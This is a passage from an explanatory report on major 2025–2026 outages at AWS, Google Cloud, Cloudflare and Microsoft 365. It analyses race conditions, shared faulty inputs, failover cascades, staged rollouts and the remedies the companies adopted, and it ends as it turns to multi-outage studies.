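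The bad checks did further damage in services built on top of the load balancer. From 7:04am, they caused automation to shut down servers that Lambda uses to run customers' code on demand. That is reasonable when replacements are available, but EC2 was still having trouble providing them. Lambda ran short of capacity, so AWS held back background jobs to prioritise requests with someone waiting for an answer. Amazon Connect, which runs call centres, had largely recovered by 5am but failed again at 7:04am. Callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence until early afternoon.

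Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, had a similar problem replacing servers. Its automation replaces a server when the server's access credentials expire. During the outage, nothing refreshed the credentials, so they expired and the automation tried to replace the servers, but EC2 could not start new ones. The affected databases were stuck partway through the replacement and stayed unavailable. Engineers stopped the backlog of replacements from growing at 6:45am, but did not restore the last database until 4:05am on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the first fault.

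### Dependencies that crossed regions

Companies use several AWS regions so that if one fails, the others keep working. This protection failed for some functions because services in other regions relied on Virginia.

Between 11:47pm and 1:20am, Redshift customers in every region were unable to run queries with credentials from IAM, AWS's identity service. Because of what AWS describes as a defect, Redshift called an IAM interface in Virginia to find out which groups a user belonged to, even if all the customer's data was in Europe. Customers who logged in with accounts stored in their own databases had no trouble. Some customers in other regions also couldn't sign in to the AWS console until 1:25am, because some sign-in methods depended on Virginia.

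The fallback for the Support Center, where customers report problems, worked as designed and still failed. AWS had prepared it for this situation. During the December 2021 outage, customers could not create support cases for almost seven hours because the support system relied on a congested internal network in Virginia. AWS (2021) promised a new system that would run across several regions.

In October 2025 the Support Center did move to another region, but it relies on a separate subsystem with customer account information to decide who may use it. The Support Center was designed to skip that subsystem and let the customer in if a request to it failed. During the outage the subsystem instead replied with invalid information, and the Support Center turned away legitimate customers until 2:40am.

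A timeout or an error message would have activated the fallback, but a wrong answer in the form of a normal one did not. This is a silent failure, as was the empty DNS reply for DynamoDB, which also arrived without an error. To cover such cases, a fallback has to check whether the content of a reply makes sense, which is harder than detecting a missing reply. Its designers also have to decide what it should do when the check is inconclusive. Letting customers into a support site by default is low-risk, but allowing a bank transfer by default would be dangerous.

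Other dependencies on Virginia are public. Route 53's data plane answers DNS queries from many locations, but its control plane, which customers use to change their records, is only in Virginia. AWS explains this in its disaster recovery guidance and advises customers to rely on the data plane when they switch to a backup. A company that plans to escape a Virginia outage by editing its DNS records may be unable to do so. During the 2021 outage, customers couldn't make these changes for seven hours.

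*Amazon Route 53 announces accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records* (2025) describes a partial remedy that AWS offered five weeks after the 2025 outage. If AWS services in Virginia become unavailable, the control plane moves to Oregon, and AWS aims to let customers change DNS records again within 60 minutes. This applies only to DNS zones where the customer has turned the option on.

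### Why three hours became fourteen

The table shows when the main parts of the outage began and how engineers ended each one.

| System | Trouble, Pacific time | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's DNS records | 11:48pm to 2:40am | restored the records by hand |
| EC2 lease manager | 11:48pm to 5:28am | limited new work and restarted hosts |
| Network Load Balancer | 5:30am to 9:36am | switched off automatic failover |
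| Network Manager | 6:21am to 10:36am | reduced its load |
| Limits on EC2 requests | 4:14am to 1:50pm | relaxed them in stages from 11:23am |
| Redshift databases | 11:47pm on 19 October to 4:05am on 21 October | stopped the backlog growing and restored databases |

Automation caused the first fault within moments, but each stage of the outage lasted until people worked out what was wrong and fixed it. They could not fully see the later problems until the earlier ones were resolved. For instance, Network Manager received its backlog only after the lease manager recovered.

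Part of the delay was deliberate. After 5:28am, many customers' requests for new servers still failed because of limits engineers had imposed to protect EC2. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) argues that a faster return to normal traffic would probably have caused new failures in systems that were still fragile. Network Manager's overload makes this plausible. However, a tested procedure for restarting the lease manager might have saved much of the long time engineers spent looking for one, and also reduced the backlog that later hit Network Manager.

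ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, independently recorded lost data at the edge of AWS's network in Virginia from 11:49pm, within a minute of the start time AWS gives. About an hour later the losses had cleared, but connections were timing out and some servers were returning errors. These measurements support AWS's times and the shift from one kind of problem to another, but they can't confirm what happened between the Enactors or inside the lease manager.

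### Repairs and limits on removing capacity

AWS left the DNS automation off until it had fixed the race condition. According to Howard, the team had a validated fix by 22 October, installed it in the first region on 24 October and had the automation running everywhere by 28 October. AWS also promised extra protection against incorrect plans. DynamoDB could run for days with its DNS records frozen because AWS adds capacity weeks or months in advance. Howard recommends designing systems so that a fault in the control plane leaves the last good settings in place. The Planner already worked this way, since an error there usually meant only that no new plan appeared, but the Enactor could still delete the settings in use.

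For EC2, AWS is building tests that put the lease manager through a recovery, in addition to its existing large-scale tests. It is also changing the limits on the systems that distribute network settings, so that they accept less work as their queues grow. In October, engineers had to impose such limits themselves after the overload had begun.

The change to the Network Load Balancer is a velocity limit, which caps how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. Suppose an application runs in three zones and needs two of them at busy times. If faulty health checks lead the load balancer to remove one zone, users notice nothing, but if it removes a second, the last zone is overloaded. A cap of one zone would keep the application running however wrong the checks were. But if two zones really did fail, the load balancer would keep sending traffic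 to one of them until a person stepped in. AWS has not said how large its cap is.

AWS had used the same idea after the S3 outage of February 2017. That outage began when a staff member tried to remove a few servers from a billing subsystem but entered part of the command incorrectly. The command removed so many servers from two other subsystems that both needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for years. S3 took more than four hours to recover. AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would leave a subsystem below its minimum capacity, according to its *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. The company also began checking its other operational tools for similar safeguards.

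A velocity limit works equally well against a typing error and a health check acting on misleading data, because it applies whatever the reason for removing capacity. It would not have prevented the DynamoDB failure, because the clean-up deleted only one plan. That was a small, routine action, but the plan held every address for the region. To prevent the failure, the clean-up would have had to check, in the same step as the deletion, that the plan was not in use.

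Howard's team is also considering reducing the number of plans. Most plans added capacity or shifted routine traffic, changes that could safely take hours, and he believes the race would never have surfaced if the Planner had produced fewer plans. AWS could send routine changes through a slow channel and keep a fast one for emergencies. But an emergency channel that engineers rarely use may not work when they need it, while the present system is in constant use.

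The most ambitious repair would limit how many customers a single failure can affect. AWS is dividing DynamoDB into cells, independent copies that each serve some of the customers. Parts of the service already ran this way in October 2025, but DNS management did not, so one bad update cut off the whole region. In the new design, each cell will have its own DNS name and its own system for managing it. Customers reach their cell through a DNS name specific to their account, but many still run older client software that uses the shared regional name. AWS can't finish the change until those customers update their software.

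## Google Cloud and Cloudflare, 2025 and 2026: one faulty record sent to every server

DynamoDB's three Enactors were backups for one another, but all three got stuck because they ran the same code on the same broken record. Shared data caused much larger failures at Google Cloud in June 2025 and at Cloudflare in November 2025. Cloudflare's servers stand between many websites and their visitors. In February 2026, a clean-up job at Cloudflare removed customers' internet addresses from the company's whole network.

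### The arithmetic of shared inputs

Suppose a service runs on ten servers, each of them down 1% of the time, and any one server can keep the service going. If the servers fail independently, the chance that all ten are down at a given moment is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

Over the age of the universe, that adds up to about four thousandths of a second. Now suppose that the servers never fail on their own, but all ten read the same settings file, which is bad 1% of the time. All ten are then down together 1% of the time, or more than three and a half days a year. Each server is down as often as before, so an engineer who measures them one at a time can't tell the two cases apart.

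Real systems have both problems. If each of n servers is down by itself with probability p, and the shared input is bad with probability q, the chance that all of them are down is

q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

Adding servers shrinks only the second term. If p is 1% and q is one in 10,000, two servers are both down about 0.02% of the time, three are all down 0.0101% of the time, and ten are all down 0.01% of the time. Beyond three servers, reliability improves noticeably only if bad inputs become rarer or are kept from reaching every server.

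A shared cause of failure may be hard to see. Gergely writes in *The Pulse* that the monitoring company Datadog ran its systems on three cloud providers but still had an outage in 2023, because its machines all installed an operating system update in the same time window. The outage cost the company $5 million. AI agents that run on the same language model also share a possible cause of failure.

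### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

A program called Service Control checks requests to Google's APIs, for example to confirm that the sender is authorised and within its quota. Each region has its own copy of the program and its own database, which should keep a fault in one region from affecting the others. But quotas apply worldwide, so Google copied every change in quota policy to all the regional databases within seconds. This let one bad record crash Service Control in every region, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full.

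On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks and released it region by region. The faulty part of the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release, so nothing went wrong. At about 10:45am Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update added a policy with blank fields. The new code tried to use a value that wasn't there, and Service Control crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

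Pingoru's copy of Google's status updates, *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), lists 76 affected cloud products and ten office products, including Gmail and Google Drive. Virtual servers already running kept running, but customers had trouble reaching the APIs and web pages they use to manage them. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that the outage also affected Spotify and some Cloudflare services. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had disabled its status page, much as the 2017 S3 outage had disabled AWS's.

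Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The new code had a "red button", a switch for turning it off, which they had used in every region within 40 minutes. Most regions recovered within two hours. In us-central1, one of the largest, so many Service Control servers restarted at once that their requests overloaded the policy database. The servers had no randomised backoff to spread the requests out. Engineers limited how quickly servers could start and moved some of the traffic to other databases, and the region recovered at 1:49pm, three hours after the outage began. The last product to recover, a service for running AI models, was back at 6:18pm.

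In its report, Google blames the outage on missing error handling and the lack of a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on gradually, starting with the company's internal projects. Google says a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, the environment where engineers test changes before release. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Hochstein (2025) asks how Google can know this, given that the code had been in production for two weeks without failing. The doubt seems justified, because a flag controls when the code becomes active, but the crash also required a policy with blank fields. If engineers had turned the flag on everywhere by 12 June, that policy would still have crashed every region.

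Google promised to copy policy data to its regions gradually, with enough time to notice problems. For a while after each change, though, regions will apply different policies, and Hochstein wonders whether that inconsistency will itself cause an outage. Google also promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that "fail open", so requests still go through if a check breaks. Failing open is reasonable for quotas, since the worst result is that some customers use too much for a few hours. But Service Control also checks authorisation, where failing open could let strangers read a customer's data, so Google will have to decide which parts should fail open.

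### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Requests to a website that uses Cloudflare pass through the company's proxy, a program that filters traffic and forwards it to the site. One part of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a program. The model uses a list of traits, called features, which the proxy reads from a file. Because attackers change tactics quickly, Cloudflare regenerated this file with a database query every five minutes and sent it to its entire network (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

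At 11:05 UTC, engineers began to change the permissions on the database cluster that ran the query. The query listed the columns of a table without specifying the database. Until then it had returned columns from only one database. With the new permissions it also returned columns from the underlying tables in a second database, so the results contained duplicates. The file normally held about 60 features, and the proxy had reserved memory for at most 200. The bad file exceeded that limit, and the proxy crashed because its code didn't handle the error. Prince says the rows more than doubled, which doesn't fully explain how 60 features became more than 200.

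Cloudflare was applying the permission change to the cluster gradually. The query produced a bad file whenever it ran on an updated part of the cluster, and a good one otherwise. With half the cluster updated, each run would have had a roughly even chance of producing a bad file, and each new file went to the whole network. Cloudflare's service therefore failed, recovered and failed again, until the change had reached the entire cluster and every new file was bad. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) describes the same pattern as seen from outside Cloudflare, where a test might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

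A small part of the database could disable the whole network for five minutes at a time, because the file it produced went to every server at once. Changing the database gradually therefore did not confine the fault to a small part of the system, as a gradual change is supposed to.

Because the failure came and went, the engineers wrongly suspected an attack. Internal faults don't usually clear up by themselves, and there had recently been several very large attacks. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time, so some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both the page and the network. Intermittent failures also make repairs hard to judge, because a useless fix can appear to work if a good file arrives just after it.

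| Time, UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:28 | first errors on customers' traffic |
| 11:32 to 13:05 | team investigates Workers KV, a data store that was failing as a result |
| 13:05 | engineers bypass the proxy for Workers KV, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | team is confident that the bot file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | engineers stop the production of new files |
| 14:30 | an older, correct file is in place and most traffic flows |
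| 17:06 | all services work normally |

X, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies affected. Customers trying to change their Cloudflare settings often couldn't log in, because the login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for human visitors, which had also failed. Some customers bypassed Cloudflare by pointing their DNS records at their own servers. X did this at about 13:40 and became reachable again, but ThousandEyes measured network delays from Tokyo of 112 milliseconds, up from 1.2. Cloudflare's repair then caused a smaller overload, as waiting login attempts and retries slowed its dashboard until about 15:30.

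Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which did not crash. It gave every request a score of zero, which indicates a bot, so websites that block bots turned away real people. The failure was silent because Cloudflare's servers returned no errors for those sites.

Cloudflare trusted the file without checking it because its own systems had produced it, and it promised to treat such files as cautiously as data from customers. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) adds that the proxy should have fallen back on tested default settings, or let traffic through without a proper bot score. At worst, bot detection would then have been less accurate for a few hours.

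Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, before these repairs were ready. Engineers were gradually rolling out protection against a security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they switched the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had been in the older proxy for years. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that the outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for 28% of its web traffic.

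The newer proxy, written in a different programming language, did not have this bug. In November, the newer version had crashed while the older one kept passing traffic. Having two different programs limited the damage both times, although Cloudflare ran both only because it was partway through replacing one with the other. The protection was incomplete, since both versions read the bad file in November and neither handled it correctly.

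### Cloudflare, 20 February 2026

Customers of Cloudflare's Bring Your Own IP service own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and have Cloudflare announce them to the rest of the internet. Other networks use these announcements to work out where to send traffic. If Cloudflare withdraws an announcement, those networks no longer have a route to the customer's servers, even if the servers are working. In February 2026, the service covered 4,306 prefixes.

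Customers regularly give up prefixes, and staff used to remove them by hand. After the two outages in 2025, Cloudflare started a company-wide repair programme, Code Orange, partly to replace risky manual work like this with automation. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes the resulting clean-up job, which regularly requested a list of prefixes awaiting deletion and then deleted them.

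The request included `pending_delete` with no value, when it should probably have included `pending_delete=true`. *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Hochstein, 2026) explains that, because the value was empty, the server's code skipped the section that selects prefixes awaiting deletion and returned its ordinary response, a list of every prefix. The job then began to delete everything on the list.

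The request was accepted without an error, and the reply was a normal list except for its suspicious length. A tool-using agent doing the same job would also have had no error message to react to.

The job started at 17:56 UTC, ten minutes after Cloudflare finished releasing the code. By the time an engineer stopped it at 18:46, it had withdrawn about 1,100 prefixes, roughly a quarter of the total. Redundancy did not protect the affected customers, because a change to Cloudflare's address database takes effect across its whole network immediately. The other customers were unaffected because the job worked through the list gradually. At about 22 prefixes a minute, it would have needed more than three hours to withdraw them all. In November, by contrast, each bad file reached the whole network at once.

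From 19:19, Cloudflare told customers that they could announce their prefixes again through its dashboard. Engineers restored about 800 prefixes at around 20:20. The job had also deleted the settings that connect some prefixes to Cloudflare's products. Engineers had to send those settings back to every machine in the network for about 300 of these prefixes, and finished at 23:03. Laravel (2026), whose hosting platform was down for about three and a quarter hours, tried the dashboard and found its prefixes locked. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, notes that affected companies might not have recognised Cloudflare as the cause.

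Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a prefix, but not a job that removed prefixes on its own. The simulated data in its test environment also did not expose the bug. The company plans to define the format of such requests more strictly, keep snapshots of its address settings so that engineers can quickly return to a working version, and add monitoring that halts changes when too many prefixes disappear or they disappear too fast. The monitoring resembles AWS's velocity limit and is the most useful of the three measures against unknown bugs.

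Hochstein considers clean-up inherently dangerous because engineers can rarely be completely sure that something is no longer in use, but leaving it in place has risks too. The DynamoDB outage of October 2025 also began with a clean-up that deleted something in use. Under Cloudflare's manual process, a person had handled the list before anything was deleted, and would probably have noticed that it contained more than 4,000 prefixes.

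### Staged rollout and its limits

In a staged rollout, a change goes first to a small group of servers or customers, then to more only if the first group stays healthy. Cloudflare already released software this way in 2025. Each new version went first to employees, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those who don't pay. Each team defined in advance which measurements would count as failure, and the system could return to the old version automatically. But changes to settings skipped all these steps and reached 90% of servers within seconds.

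The table shows how little time that left.

| Outage | Spread of the bad change | Time until engineers stopped it | Time until full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | worldwide in seconds | 40 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | whole network, every few minutes | 3 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | whole network in seconds | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
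| Cloudflare, February 2026 | a quarter of prefixes in 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 5.1 hours |

Nobody can diagnose a fault in the seconds it takes to spread, so the protection has to be built into the system that distributes the change. In the formula above, staging multiplies q by the chance that the early stages miss the fault. If they catch nine in ten bad inputs, outages that hit every server at once become one-tenth as common.

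The early stages of a rollout can catch a fault only if it shows up there. Google released its new code region by region in May 2025, but no stage could reveal the crash because it depended on a policy record that didn't exist until two weeks later. Hochstein compares such code to a land mine that nobody steps on during the rollout. If Google had also released the policy record in stages, the first region to receive it would have crashed and the others could have kept running.

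By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished its repair programme. A new system called Snapstone bundles changes to settings into packages, releases them in stages and reverses them if servers start to fail. A server that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one. If it has none, it lets traffic through wherever a reduced service is better than no service. Cloudflare predicts that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. The prediction is plausible because keeping the old file would by itself have prevented the crash. February's outage is the only Cloudflare outage on Haranas's list for 2026, but outages this large are so rare that several months without one are weak evidence that the repairs worked.

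Cloudflare also has AI reviewers check all its code against written rules, one of which bans the command that crashed the proxy in November. The company says these rules would have blocked the faulty code behind both of its 2025 outages. A bug like February's is harder to catch this way, because the fault lay in how the two programs interacted, and neither contained an obviously forbidden step.

Staging also delays updates. If Cloudflare sent its bot file out in four stages, five minutes apart, the last servers would get each file 15 minutes late, and attackers would have 15 more minutes to use a new trick on them. Gergely points out that staging settings changes slows every release and takes a lot of work to set up, and thinks smaller companies are often better off without it. The delay is easier to justify for Cloudflare, because in November a single bad file took down much of its network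 for three hours.

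## Microsoft 365, November 2026: failover that moved load onto failing servers

Microsoft's servers failed one after another, unlike Google's and Cloudflare's, which failed together because they all read the same bad record. Microsoft's servers shared a defect that did no harm under ordinary load, but each time one stopped, failover moved its traffic to the others and pushed them closer to stopping too. The outage began on 12 November 2026 and left most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service, unable to reach their mailboxes. It also disrupted Teams, which handles calls and chat, and a dozen other products.

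Reuters' *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) reports that the outage caused trouble for governments from Australia and Japan to the US, and for trading firms and airlines. Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*, describes a German theme park hotel where the outage blocked chlorine alerts and 15 guests were injured. The alerts apparently relied on Microsoft's cloud, and the hotel's staff probably hadn't planned for losing it. The often repeated figure of 74 affected countries is less reliable. Heer (2026), in *The Microsoft Outage Is a Warning for the World*, points out that it comes from Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, not from Microsoft.

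### A defect that needed three conditions

In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) traces the outage to a Windows defect that had not caused trouble before. It affected the gateway servers that handle Exchange Online traffic, which use a configuration that standard Windows machines don't. Under increased load, the defect made a server stop responding. On the day of the outage, planned maintenance had reduced the gateways' capacity, Teams traffic had shifted onto them, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says the combined strain was within normal limits and would not have caused a disruption without the defect.

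According to the preliminary report that Microsoft sent customers on 15 November, the defect arrived in July with an update built for these gateways (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). It caused contention for a lock inside a Windows process, so tasks had to queue for the lock.

This lock contention can be worse on more powerful machines. Suppose every request must hold the lock for 20 millionths of a second, so at most 50,000 requests a second can get through. If each processor core can handle 2,000 requests a second, a server with 16 cores handles 32,000 and never reaches the lock's limit. A server with 64 cores could handle 128,000 without the lock, but the lock limits it to 50,000, and any further requests wait and take up memory. Microsoft had focused its load tests on machines with fewer cores, where the contention was milder. The update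 passed those tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without problems.

A second example shows how such a defect can stay hidden for so long. Its numbers are hypothetical, except for the lost capacity, which Microsoft's preliminary report put at nearly 14%. Suppose the gateways normally run at 65% of their rated load, and the defect makes a server freeze at 90%. The lost capacity would raise the load on the remaining servers to 65 / 0.86, or about 76%. If Teams traffic adds a tenth, the load reaches 83%, and if the daily peak adds another tenth, it reaches 91%. Any two of these three increases would leave the servers below 90%, and servers without the defect could handle all three.

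### What changed between the reports

The preliminary report attributed the lost capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, while the final report attributed it to planned maintenance. Both may refer to the same event, but the difference matters for prevention because a company can postpone maintenance when another service needs the spare capacity.

According to the preliminary report, more than 80% of the gateways were unresponsive at the lowest point, within two hours of the start. This figure and the 14% come only from the preliminary report, but the final report confirms the duration of 23 hours and 50 minutes. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report, gives the period of impact as 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day. Microsoft declared the incident resolved only at 04:15 on 14 November, after further monitoring and clearing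 a backlog of email. Many customers had service back sooner. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, writes that his email was down for nearly 18 hours.

Microsoft's statements during the outage were even less reliable. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects several of them. In one, the company said that servers were failing automated health checks and that increased traffic was not the cause. In another, it blamed an issue from an earlier network capacity upgrade that surfaced after a recent network change. But according to the final report, increased load was a necessary part of the explanation. The health checks probably did fail, but this was a symptom, since a frozen server can't answer a check.

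### How failover spread the overload

When a gateway stopped responding, its traffic moved automatically to servers that still worked. This is safe only if those servers have enough room.

If ten servers each run at 80% of their limit, together they carry as much traffic as eight servers can handle at their limit. The group can lose two servers and still carry that traffic, but a third failure leaves the remaining seven overloaded.

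| Servers still working | Load on each, as a share of its limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 80% |
| 9 | 89% |
| 8 | 100% |
| 7 | 114% |
| 6 | 133% |
| 5 | 160% |
| 2 | 400% |

If overloaded servers stop, the remaining seven will all fail without any further fault, and each failure will speed up the next. In general, n servers running at a share u of their limit can lose at most n × (1 − u) of them without overloading the rest. Ten servers at 60% could lose four. Lowering the limit has the same effect as raising the load, so a hidden defect that makes servers freeze at a lower load removes spare capacity that operators believe they have.

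Without failover, losing three of the ten servers would cut off 30% of users and not affect the rest. With failover and servers that freeze when overloaded, everyone loses service. The best outcome is for the seven remaining servers to reject the traffic they can't handle and serve seven eighths of users. But rejecting a request takes processor time and memory, and the defect used up both on the gateways. Something in front of the gateways would have had to keep traffic below the level at which they froze, and nobody knew that level until that day.

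Engineers can also restrict where failover sends traffic. If the ten servers form two separate groups of five, three failures can bring down only one group, and half the users keep their service. However, two failures can now cause an outage, whereas a single pool of ten would survive them. If both failures fall in the same group, which happens 44% of the time when failures are random, three servers are left with the work of four and that group collapses.

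By contrast, Exchange Online and Teams could share Microsoft's gateways. According to the preliminary report, the Teams traffic arrived there because of a failover. Sharing spare capacity saves money as long as the two services don't need it at the same time, but trouble in one can use up the spare capacity the other relies on.

### Why recovery took almost a day

Restarted gateways failed again because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. In the ten-server example, the first server to return to an empty group would have to do the work of eight unless operators blocked most of the traffic. Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for a failure this broad.

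During the outage, Microsoft acknowledged that its actions had not helped as much as it expected. Its engineers isolated part of the infrastructure, restarted it and let traffic back in to see whether it stayed stable. More than 12 hours into the outage, Microsoft reported only "marginal success", according to an Al Jazeera article that Heer quotes. By then it was late evening on the US East Coast and the daily peak had passed, but the gateways had not recovered. This fits a metastable failure with the waiting traffic as the sustaining effect, but only partly, because the defect was still on the servers and kept their real limit low.

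Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for Copilot and agents, said the usual ways of undoing a bad change, such as rollback, feature flags and "flighting" (Microsoft's term for staged rollout), could not quickly reverse a defect that was several months old. Google's faulty code in June 2025 had come with an off switch, but Microsoft's engineers had to write a new update that returned the Windows code to its earlier behaviour. They then restored service in stages, checking that each stage was stable, which the company says took longer but prevented a relapse.

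Confusion added to the delay. According to internal memos reported by Reuters and cited in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026), engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats, and the diagnostic data they needed was spread over several internal tracking systems. One vice president compared the situation to a "fog of war".

### What Microsoft is changing

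Microsoft responded with a "Code Red", its most urgent internal priority. *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026) reports that the company wants to resolve future worldwide incidents within an hour, contain failures faster and give engineers a clearer view of them. Some of the next steps in the final report run into 2027, and others have no date yet. Lamanna said the outage had used up roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures, which implies an allowance of about 2.4 hours a year, or 99.97% availability.

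Microsoft is unlikely to meet the one-hour target through faster diagnosis alone. Google found the cause of its June 2025 outage within minutes, but one large region still took three hours to recover. Containing failures is more promising, because capping traffic to restarted servers or isolating groups of servers from each other works before anyone knows the cause.

Microsoft also plans to use more AI agents to sift through data and help engineers diagnose problems. Agents could help search scattered records, but they need checking, as AWS learned when its assistant mistook an effect of the DynamoDB outage for the cause. They must be able to run when Microsoft 365 is down, because the November outage disabled Copilot, the company's AI assistant, along with email.

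### The dispute over AI and that month's outages

Several other organisations had outages within days of Microsoft's, and some people blamed AI. The table combines details from Walker (2026), *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, and Deutscher (2026), *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*. The FAA regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, and the NSA is a US intelligence agency.

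| Outage | Effect | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 to 13 November | most Exchange Online users without email, some for almost a day | defect from July, high load and reduced capacity |
| FAA, 13 November | more than 12,000 cancelled flights | router trouble in Arkansas; a flood of traffic destabilised old equipment |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | delays to transactions involving other banks | internal software bug |
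| United Airlines, 16 November | pilots' applications down for 30 minutes, fewer than 150 flights affected | unspecified technology problem |
| NSA's classified network, 17 November | internal network down | unspecified technical problem |

Apple also had a disruption and attributed it to a technical issue. US officials looked for signs of cyberattacks and ruled them out.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing to the disruptions. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said authorities believed companies were causing them by patching security flaws "on much larger scale" than before. AI models had found thousands of flaws in recent months, so administrators had to install more patches and had less time to prepare each one. Walker adds that AI has also sped up coding, which can leave reviewers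 with more code than they can check properly.

Clayton's explanation is plausible, but the causes in the table do little to support it, because none is listed as a security patch. Microsoft's defect did arrive in an update, but that was in July, and the gateways failed when their load rose in November. Officials may have unreleased evidence, especially about the outages whose causes remain unspecified. Hurried patching is a general risk, but nobody has yet publicly tied it to a particular failure that week.

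Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, rejected the link to AI. She called the outages cascading failures, "a decades-old phenomenon" that she said has nothing to do with writing or releasing code with AI. The description fits Microsoft's outage well and may also fit the flood of traffic at the FAA, but the Chase bug shows no obvious sign of a cascade. A cascade also explains how a small fault grows but not where it came from, so her argument alone doesn't rule out Clayton's explanation or a role for AI-written code.

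Microsoft said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Heer finds this denial hard to trust because Microsoft sells AI development tools. The concern is reasonable, since outsiders can't check how Microsoft's engineers wrote the July update. Still, doubt about the company's motives is not evidence that AI was involved, and the defect, the load tests that missed it and the failover explain the outage without any AI.

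David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, was more concerned about haste and cost-cutting. "We're cutting out the cross checks, we're cutting out the tests," he said. Microsoft's outage partly supports this. The load tests concentrated on the wrong machines, and the automated recovery could not handle a broad failure. These safeguards were inadequate, but only a comparison with earlier practice could show that Microsoft had removed safeguards, as Woods says companies are doing. A commentator interviewed by Al Jazeera blamed the departure of experienced engineers, an explanation that is equally hard to test from outside the company.

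Downdetector's figures cast doubt on whether there was an unusual run of outages. The site received nearly 6 million problem reports from the US in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But the previous 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. Reports can be high when outages are few because the number of reports depends on how many people use the failed services. Microsoft and Chase have so many users that an outage at either could produce a record weekly total.

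Outages also cluster by chance. An average of five major outages in 30 days is 1.17 a week. If they occur independently, the chance of three or more in a given week is about 11%, so such a week should happen about six times a year. Even if all three of the month's major outages fell in the same week, that would not be remarkable. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, has similarly said that people see patterns everywhere and mistake coincidences for conspiracies. The count is not evidence against a slow rise, though. If hurried patches or weaker testing added one major outage every two months, the monthly average would rise from 5 to 5.5, and it would take years of counts to distinguish that from chance.

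## How often these mechanisms appear in studies of many outages

The outages at Amazon, Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft are well documented because they were so large, so they are a poor guide to how common such failures are. Several research teams have collected dozens or hundreds of incidents and counted the causes. Their figures are hard to compare because the teams used different records and classified the causes differently.

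### Public outages from 2009 to 2015

*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) covers 597 outages at 32 popular services, including Gmail, Netflix and Amazon's EC2. The researchers searched the web for outages at each service in each month over seven years, read the first 30 results of each search, and found 1,247 news articles and company reports. At least four of them reviewed each outage, and they assigned it one or more of 13 causes, using only causes that a source had stated. If a company blamed "a configuration problem", they did not guess whether a person or a program had made the mistake.

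For 355 of the outages, no source gave a cause. The other 242 had 340 cause labels in total, most often upgrades (54), network failures (52) and software bugs (51). Overload appeared in 31 outages and the failure of another service in 28. The paper puts overload at 9% because it counts shares of labels, but overload appeared in 13% of the 242 outages. Overload often came with another cause. Of the 31 outages, 12 were also labeled as configuration problems and 11 as bugs, and some may have had both labels.

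The researchers also asked why these services failed even though they had spare equipment. A spare helps only if software detects the fault, failover switches to the spare, and the spare then works. For each step, they found outages in which it failed. At Facebook in 2010, an automated repair for a configuration error made client programs flood a database with queries, and failed queries triggered more queries. At Google App Engine in 2015, automatic protection against attacks diverted some traffic to a test to check that visitors were human, and clients retried more in response. These examples of failed recovery are the paper's most useful finding about cascades, but it doesn't count how often such failures occurred.

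The main weakness is that the sample depends on what companies and journalists chose to publish. One social media service averaged 23 reported outages a year, far more than most, largely because the company announced them itself.

### Incidents inside Microsoft

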